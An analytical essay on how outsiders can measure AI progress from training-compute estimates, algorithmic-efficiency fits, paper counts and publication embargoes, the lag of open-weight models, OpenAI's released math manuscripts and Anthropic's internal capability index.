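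Closed developers publish neither the total nor the active parameter count of their models, but prices give some indication of size. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, notes that OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token, and thinks the difference probably reflects the model's size. However, a price also includes a profit margin, and a company may set it high to discourage use of a model it can't serve at scale.

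Using more compute to answer questions can also make a model look better than it is. Developers often hide a reasoning model's intermediate steps from users, and they can run several attempts and submit the best. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on a test, on every attempt. If it gets five attempts at each problem and a checker picks out any correct answer, its score rises from 40% to 92%. The model is the same, but an outsider who sees only the two scores would conclude that it had improved greatly.

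Model names also complicate compute estimates. GPT-5 is several models behind a router, so a single compute figure for "GPT-5" may belong to a different model from the one that earned a given score. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained R1 by refining its earlier model V3, so two names share one pre-training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) therefore counts them as one model. Treating V3 and R1 as separate training runs would count most of the compute twice.

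### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's 2025 models show how a trend in training compute can mislead. Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT generation used about 100 times more training compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

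The explanation is post-training, which until 2024 typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training so productive that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pre-training compute tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch's hypothetical example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could instead use $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had while competing with Anthropic. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this.

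GPT-5 was nevertheless a large advance. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used before Epoch rescaled it into the ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. That gain of 0.56 took OpenAI roughly half a year, while the frontier normally gains about 0.55 in a full year. Training compute, used as a proxy for progress, would have shown a decline from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The estimates in this case cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to press figures used by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. It is also unclear what the final run should include, because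 a small model trained on text from a large one benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

### Which models have no figure

Costa's August 2026 audit of 27 closed and 35 open-weight models shows how uneven the public record has become. Compute figures are missing for 19 of the closed models, including every one released in 2026, and for none of the open ones. By contrast, METR's time horizons are available for 26 closed models and no open ones.

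Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, 43 have a compute figure and 26 have a time horizon, but only seven have both. If the gaps were random, about 18 would. Those seven are also clustered in time, so they can't show much about how compute relates to capability today. Costa chose the sample, but selection is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the gaps match the split between closed and open models almost perfectly. Many of the 43 compute figures are also Epoch AI's estimates rather than disclosures, so the public knows less about compute than it would if developers had disclosed them all.

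A developer's decision to disclose figures depends on whether it sells access to its models, on its competitors and on the year, all of which are related to how much compute it uses and how efficiently. A trend fitted to the models with figures is therefore mostly a trend in open models, and it would miss a change of pace at OpenAI or Anthropic unless open developers changed pace too. If the figures were missing by chance, the trend would lose only some precision.

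Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023 but had compute figures for only 44. Filling the other 26 gaps with the average of the known figures would probably understate the missing models' compute if they were the largest, and overstate it if they were small models from obscure laboratories. The safest course is to give each missing figure a range and check whether the conclusion holds at both ends.

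### Separating compute from efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer needs less training compute to reach the same capability. Despite the name, it includes gains from better data. Ho and colleagues measured it with a simple equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability score and F its training compute. The slope k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute. The term b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and a higher b means that less compute achieves the same C. Rearranging gives F = e^((C − b)/k), so if b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by

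annual efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k)

To find k, they used three of Meta's model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the four sizes in each family were trained by the same recipe and differed in little but compute. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the record-setting models, leaving out those that had learned from larger models' outputs, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. This means the compute a developer needed to match a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

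The range is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. Llama 2 alone has a k of 0.20, which implies a 4-fold gain per year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. When they estimated k from all models with compute figures instead of within families, they got 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7-fold per year. That gain is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope fitted across all of them overstates the effect of compute by including some of the improvement that came from methods.

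The equation also attributes about 0.30 of the frontier's annual gain of 0.55 to b, which leaves 0.25 for compute. With k at 0.168, compute would have to grow 4.5-fold a year to account for the 0.25. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6-fold a year for the largest training runs.

The fit is less reassuring than it looks, because the largest training runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Even threefold growth over that period is only about 1.6-fold a year, which explains 0.07 of the annual gain of 0.55. Efficiency would have to account for the remaining 0.48, which under the equation means gains of about 17 times a year instead of 6. The same capability scores can therefore imply very different efficiency gains, depending on compute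 figures that nobody outside the companies can check.

### Why imputed compute can't measure efficiency

It is tempting to fill the gaps by imputing compute from capability and then to use the completed data to measure efficiency. The argument is circular. Imputing F with a fixed value of b, call it b₀, means solving the equation for ln F:

ln F = (C − b₀)/k

An analyst who then tries to recover b for that model gets

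b = C − k ln F = C − (C − b₀) = b₀

The calculation gives every model the same b, regardless of its real efficiency. The measured efficiency gain is therefore always zero, and the calculation attributes all progress to compute. With the figures above, compute would seem to grow about 26-fold a year, because the true 4.5-fold growth is multiplied by the undetected sixfold efficiency gain.

The error can be large. GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, so a fixed relation between score and training compute implies that it used e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times, as much compute. Epoch AI thinks it used less than GPT-4.5. This is an extreme case, since GPT-5 reasons and GPT-4.5 doesn't, but studies of the frontier have to make comparisons like this.

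Epoch AI declined to impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro in its own list because Google released that model later than the ones whose compute it had imputed. Methods had improved in the meantime, so the estimate would probably have been too high. Imputed figures can still help to judge whether a model has passed a legal threshold, but a study of efficiency should leave them out and use figures calculated from parameters and tokens or from hardware.

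### Why published rates range from 3 to 60

Estimates of efficiency gains differ partly because the data are poor and partly because the estimates measure different things. Most discussions start from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, which found a gain of about 3 times a year in pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a summary from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares that figure with its own much higher estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates close to the lower figure: a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times a year based on the falling price of using open models.

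| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper led by Ho | About 3 times | Pre-training compute for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, capability frontier | 6 times (1 to 50) | Efficiency of the most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues, quality frontier | 9 times (3 to 40) | Efficiency of the models that get most out of their compute |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Fall in the least compute needed to match an existing score, 2023–2025 |

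MIRI's figure measures how fast the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls. For each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the analysis found every model that reached the level with less compute than any before it, and fitted a line to the falling compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Developers who reach a level later have an easier task because they know it is reachable, may know how someone else reached it, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. The estimate also includes post-training, which the 2024 paper left out. It is therefore useful for judging how soon models trained with less compute will match today's best, but it would greatly overstate how far improved methods alone advance the frontier.

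The individual lines are erratic. The one for an index score of 45 implies a fall of about 30,000 times a year, based on less than seven months of data. In the discussion under the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. Without those two models, the estimates were 16 and 44 times a year, and the reader withdrew that claim. The missing closed models are a harder problem to resolve. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute. If so, including its compute figure would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply. The reader thought that leaving out closed models would usually make the estimate too low instead, but the direction of the error can't be determined without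 their compute figures.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveyed published estimates of how fast pre-training efficiency grows, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It also acknowledges a weakness in another paper by the same author, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill had argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

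A tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is puzzling because the two models have broadly similar designs. Better data may explain much of the gain. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute.

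The other explanation is that some improvements raise efficiency more at larger scales. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating these trends to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although none of the experiments went beyond 10¹⁸. If this pattern holds, efficiency gains depend partly on growth in compute, so a company that stopped increasing its compute would also see its efficiency gains slow.

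### The "secret sauce" study

Efficiency also differs between companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro with this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

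The period effect captures methods that spread across the whole field, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others in every period. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in orders of magnitude.

By these estimates, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and period, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. Some of these differences may come from compute missing from the data. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, are known for training on synthetic data, and if a large model produced that data, its compute isn't counted in the small model's total.

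The results are weakest for the companies that disclose least. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the range within one standard error runs from 1.4-fold to nearly 80-fold. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise, and none of the three is clearly distinguishable from no advantage. The study shows that some developers have a "secret sauce", but not whether the leading closed ones do.

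Shared methods improved by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. That is a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, in line with the lower estimates in the table. But the whole gain appears between the first and middle periods, so the annual figure is a poor guide to a steady rate.

Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. Scaling alone could account for the entire improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. In Ho and colleagues' equation, compute accounts for less than half of the frontier's growth. Much of the disagreement comes from GPT-4.5's compute, which is undisclosed. Mertens and colleagues took the size and training data of closed models from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table keeps their coefficient of 0.79 and their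 compute figure for Llama 2 70B, and changes only the figure for GPT-4.5. The total improvement between the two models is 2.5 log-odds.

| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Increase over Llama 2 70B | Improvement explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 81 times | 1.5 (60%) |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 260 times | 1.9 (76%) |
| Forum comment, 100 to 200 times DeepSeek-R1 | 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ | 380 to 760 times | 2.0 to 2.3 (81 to 91%) |
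| LifeArchitect.ai | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000 times | 2.9 (more than 100%) |

The second row is probably nearest the truth. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing a plan for another tenfold jump, and the forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* also puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at about a factor of ten. With either of the two lower figures, compute no longer explains all of the improvement, and better methods must account for the rest. The study's conclusion that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model also followed from the highest figure, and it largely disappears with Epoch AI's figure.

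Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and found that compute was still the main driver of frontier performance, so the broad finding doesn't depend on GPT-4.5. But removing those estimates also removed the large closed models, so the repeat analysis provides little evidence about the frontier that most people want to measure. The researchers also excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models used to answer. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on training compute.

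### What a 2.2-fold error does to an annual rate

Even without circularity, errors in compute estimates quickly swamp an annual rate. Say that one model needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another reached the same capability a year later with 1 × 10²⁵, an efficiency gain of 6 times. If the first figure is 2.2 times too low and the second 2.2 times too high, the true gain is

6 × 2.2 × 2.2 ≈ 29 times

If the errors run the other way, it is

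6 ÷ (2.2 × 2.2) ≈ 1.2 times

The two errors are unlikely to be this large and in opposite directions. If they are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a factor of about 3.0 instead of 4.8. The gain could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 times. That range covers most of the published estimates, so comparing a single pair of models can't show which is right. If each figure were off by a factor of 5, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the estimated sixfold gain could really be a gain of 150 times or a loss.

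More time between the models reduces the error in the estimated yearly gain, because the same total error is spread over more years. The table assumes a measured gain of 6 times a year throughout.

| Time between models | Range if the errors are independent | Range if they are opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 to 56 times a year | 0.3 to 141 |
| 1 year | 2.0 to 18 | 1.2 to 29 |
| 2 years | 3.4 to 10 | 2.7 to 13 |
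| 4 years | 4.5 to 7.9 | 4.0 to 8.9 |

Over six months, the data can't show whether efficiency improved. Over four years, they can distinguish a sixfold yearly gain from a threefold or sixteenfold one. But a longer period only helps with random errors. If the later figure comes from a curve fitted to older models, it is too high by all the efficiency gained since those models, and that error grows every year.

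## Reading paper counts, embargoes and the lag of open models

For years, outsiders learned most of what they knew about the design of AI models from research papers. A company that publishes fewer papers may be discovering less or keeping more to itself. A count of papers can't distinguish between the two, but the speed with which other developers match a company's results gives some evidence about what it is hiding.

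### What a paper count measures

The number of papers a developer publishes depends on how much research it does, what share it clears for publication and how long each paper takes to appear. If R is the research, counted in potential papers, s the share cleared and d the delay, then

papers published at time t = s × R(t − d)

If s and d stay constant, the paper count tracks research output with a lag of some months. Suppose a developer produces 100 potential papers a year and lowers the share it clears for publication from 80% to 60%. Its count falls from 80 to 60, although it does as much research as before. If its research had grown by a third over the same period, the count would have stayed at 80, and neither change would have been visible in it.

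The total number of AI papers is a poor substitute for a count by developer, because most papers come from universities and companies that don't build frontier models. A developer's share of the total can also mislead. If a company publishes 200 papers every year while the field grows from 50,000 papers a year to 60,000, its share falls by a sixth even though it publishes as much as before.

Researchers also change employers. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki on people who had left Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, in the previous 12 months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If those researchers publish less in their new jobs, the number of papers falls even if they work at the same pace.

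### Restrictions on publication

The leading companies began to restrict publication well before 2026. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024), published by the news site Semafor, reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Anthropic still promised to publish all its safety research but held back its findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. A paper count that combines safety and capabilities research could therefore rise while Anthropic published nothing about how to build a stronger model.

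Daniel Zhang of Stanford HAI told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. This is a problem for any paper count, because a paper that omits the important details counts as much as one that includes them.

The most specific evidence comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report on Google DeepMind. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine the company releasing Google's transformer papers now. DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

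An embargo only delays a paper, but DeepMind also seems to have blocked some papers entirely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays this from the same report. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the published papers give an incomplete and overly favourable picture of Google's models.

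These articles all depend on one newspaper's interviews with current and former staff, so they count as one source. They establish fairly well that DeepMind tightened its rules, but they don't say how many papers it delayed or stopped. The rules may also have affected the research itself. Zeki's researchers suggested to Fortune that the rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists, so secrecy could cause a real slowdown at one company by driving its researchers to others.

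### Correcting for delay

Recent work looks scarce because many of the papers about it haven't appeared yet. Suppose 30% of a developer's papers appear within six months of the work, 70% within a year and all of them within 18 months. If 30 papers have appeared about work done six months ago, an analyst can estimate the eventual total by dividing 30 by 0.3, which gives 100.

The correction fails if the developer changes its publication rules. Suppose it puts a six-month embargo on half its new papers. Out of 100 papers, only 50 can then appear within six months, and 30% of those is 15. Dividing 15 by 0.3 gives an estimate of 50, so research seems to have halved. The right divisor is now 0.15, but the analyst can't learn this from older papers.

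The next table shows the same batch of work over two years, with the old correction used throughout. The developer originally produced 100 papers per batch.

| Time since the work | Six-month embargo on half the papers | Half the papers never cleared | Half as much research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 papers, estimate 50 | 15 papers, estimate 50 | 15 papers, estimate 50 |
| 12 months | 50 papers, estimate 71 | 35 papers, estimate 50 | 35 papers, estimate 50 |
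| 18 months | 85 papers, estimate 85 | 50 papers, estimate 50 | 50 papers, estimate 50 |
| 24 months | 100 papers, estimate 100 | 50 papers, estimate 50 | 50 papers, estimate 50 |

Six months into a drop in paper counts, an embargo, a permanent refusal to publish and a real fall in research all look the same. An embargo becomes apparent within a year or two, when the delayed papers appear. Paper counts never distinguish the other two, however long the analyst waits.

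Counting papers by publication date also shows a false decline, but a smaller one. With one such batch every half-year, the count falls from 100 per half-year to 85, 80 and 85, then returns to 100. If DeepMind's embargo took effect in April 2025 and its papers followed these hypothetical timings, the dip would have ended by about October 2026. Any papers still missing after that would be ones DeepMind had refused to clear or had never written.

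### Two precedents

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made the best-known inference from missing papers in early 1942. He and fellow physicist Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. While serving in the air force, Flyorov looked through American journals in a university library for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that the United States had made the subject secret because it was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April.

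Flyorov had stronger evidence than a falling number of papers. A busy subject and its best-known authors had disappeared from the journals, and there was an obvious military reason. But he couldn't tell from their absence how far the Americans had got. Their first nuclear reactor didn't run until December 1942, eight months after his letter.

A fall in publications can also mean that companies are doing less scientific research. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that publications by scientists at large companies fell in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006, but patenting did not. They attributed the fall to companies withdrawing from scientific research rather than to a change in publication practices, and linked the withdrawal to globalisation and a narrower range of business.

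In both cases fewer papers appeared, but the Americans had increased their research while the companies had cut theirs. Other evidence was needed to tell the two cases apart. Capability scores can provide such evidence for AI developers, as patents did for Arora and his colleagues. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) kept rising by about 14 points a year while companies tightened their publication rules, so a general collapse in their research is unlikely. The scores don't rule out a shift from basic research to product development, which could slow progress years later.

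### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Another test for hidden methods is how long a developer without access to them takes to reach the same results. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and announced that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason before answering, but it didn't publish the training recipe. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with downloadable weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

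The essay *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares this with GPT-4. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match that model's abilities. So OpenAI's most important unpublished method of 2024 gave it a shorter lead over open developers than GPT-4 did in 2023. Part of the reason may be that rivals had already learned the main idea from the announcement and knew that it worked.

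R1 didn't fully catch up, though. The essay found a remaining gap on the WeirdML tests, and DeepSeek's revised R1, released in May 2025, 162 days after the full o1, still scored slightly below o1 on Epoch AI's index (142.2 against 142.8). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as the leading closed ones. A rival can therefore reproduce a method, and most of the test scores, before it has an equally useful product.

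### How far behind open models are

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by three months on average since January 2023, or about 7 ECI points. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months and 8 points.

To calculate the lag for a given day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test for significance, Epoch refits the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores. The open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient, because the open model may well be weaker. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew from four months to six.

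The 8-point gap supports the longer figure. At the frontier's usual rate of 14.2 points a year, 8 points take nearly seven months, while a four-month lag corresponds to only 4.7 points. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, 153 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level with 153.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely.

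Other tests give lags from about three to seven months.

| Test | Open model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's cyber evaluations | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
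| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The Artificial Analysis figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and the last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from February on short cyber tasks and like one from the previous November on longer ones. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed in AISI's cyber tests, but it widened slightly on the ECI, so there is no clear overall trend.

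These estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind developers' hidden methods. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which is consistent with signs that their developers optimise harder for public ones. The estimates also leave out unreleased models at OpenAI or Anthropic, however far ahead they are.

The size of the gap between developers also depends on the unit of measurement. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any test with a maximum score, the score gap between a well-funded developer and one on a fixed budget eventually shrinks to zero, as long as both keep gaining effective compute. If one model's error rate falls from 40% to 5% and the other's from 20% to 2.5%, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.5, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes throughout. Measuring the lag in months partly avoids this problem because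 stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the date on which the frontier passed a given score.

### What a change in the lag would mean

The lag of open models could widen because closed developers have found methods that others can't copy, because they have more chips, or because of a change in who publishes weights. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, but Meta didn't release its weights. If it had, as it did with Llama, the gap between the best open and closed models on 23 April would have been 4.2 points instead of 7.8.

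A narrowing lag could mean that hidden methods have spread or that closed models are improving more slowly. Suppose open models are 8 points behind and both groups gain 14.2 points a year, until the closed group's pace halves. The gap shrinks to 4 points in just under seven months. The lag in months stays the same during that time, because the open models are still matching scores that the closed ones reached before the slowdown. The lag then falls to zero over the next seven months. The gap in points reacts sooner but depends more on the scale, so an analyst should report both.

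Restricted releases can produce a similar pattern without any slowdown. Outsiders compare open models with the public frontier, so

measured lag = lag behind the internal frontier − release lag

If open models are 7.5 months behind the best internal models, and companies release those models after 3.5 months, the measured lag behind released models is four months. If companies start holding models for 6.5 months, the measured lag falls to one month. Open models then appear to have nearly caught up, although they are still 7.5 months behind the best internal models.

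That example assumes open developers improve independently, and many may not. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and can copy some of its abilities without learning how they were produced. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that the method has spread. If closed developers withhold their best models, followers that rely on distillation have nothing new to copy and may slow down too, leaving the measured lag unchanged. The same would happen if progress at the closed companies really slowed, so a stable lag of a few months is weak evidence that the internal frontier is advancing as before.

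### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model without revealing how it had built the model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Some families include several consequences or alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts isn't the number of problems solved, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out.

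OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families and the average amount of computing used per result, equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company did not name the model.

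A correct proof is evidence of capability even if nobody knows the model's design, but proofs are hard to check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors.

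A Lean check also has limits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge on OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code probably contained a valid solution, so the result may stand even though the paper doesn't explain it.

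The ratio of 372 published families to 4,000 attempts, about 9%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of problems the model solved, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, and a family needn't correspond to one problem. The average time is equally hard to interpret. If it covers only successful attempts, and each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours per published family. Sutherland told Scientific American that outsiders should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as unverified until they can use the model, and he has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too.

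The release would also distort a count of OpenAI's papers by adding 722 in one day, although the work was older. The file name of one withdrawn manuscript includes the date 18 September, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* shows that the company had been testing unreleased models on open problems since at least the spring. Some advances could be counted twice. Engadget lists the four-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, among the October results, and on 26 October OpenAI announced a proof for any number of dimensions. That day it also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI withheld this 1,147-page proof for a committee to examine, so the claim could appear in a list of advances long before anyone outside could test it.

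Outsiders would need the full list of problems, including those the model failed to solve, and the limits on each attempt to measure pace from such results. OpenAI could then test a later model on the same unsolved problems under the same limits and publish the difference without disclosing either model's design. It would have to exclude any problems whose solutions had been published in the meantime.

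## Using the developers' own measurements of their pace

Outsiders first see a model when its developer announces or releases it. The developer has the scores of every earlier version, the date staff began using each one, the compute behind each training run and the results of failed runs. It can also ask its researchers what made a new model better. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of their own pace that draw on this knowledge. They are the closest thing the public has to a measure of the developers' most advanced internal models, but outsiders can recalculate very little of what they report.

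### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its measure, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for the ECI and added its own test results. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests link the public and internal data, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

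To measure its pace, Anthropic took each model's best-scoring configuration and kept only the models that advanced the company's own frontier. It then fitted a line that changes slope at a breakpoint, as Ho and colleagues had done, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three models before the latest release as the breakpoint, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Moving the break from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changes the slope before the break, which goes from 15.5 to 15.7 points a year, but it raises the slope after the break from 28.8 to 67.4. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later, so the highest ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, 4.3, depends on one new model and two months. Over 61 days, an error of one point changes the slope by 6 points a year. Anthropic later estimated Mythos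 Preview's score at 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio anywhere from about 3.3 to 5.8.

Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then. The upward bend appeared each time, but its size varied a lot. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain, and Anthropic acknowledges that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. An outsider can apply the same method to public scores but can't check the figures Anthropic reported, because the internal results aren't public.

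### The same measure in later cards

A single model above the trend could be the start of faster progress or a one-off jump. Anthropic's later cards help tell these apart.

| Card | Model | Position on the AECI trend |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 5.8 points above the earlier trend |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 point above it, within the usual error |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | On the trend |
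| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Above it by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Above it, level with Mythos 5 |

The first two rows use a trend of 13.6 points a year, which Anthropic gave in its card for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of that trend. Opus 4.7, the model the public received, was close to it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company published a chart showing how far Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos Preview. Anyone tracking only public releases would have concluded that Anthropic kept to its usual pace that month. Opus 4.8, whose card came out in May, didn't advance the company's frontier either.

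Mythos 5 was the first real test. In its June card, Anthropic gave it 161.3 points, 2.4 more than the best version of Mythos Preview. That gain took 63 days, a rate of 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old trend. Anthropic concluded that the trend line had shifted upwards once and then continued at its earlier slope. It called the result inconsistent with the kind of acceleration in which each model speeds up work on the next.

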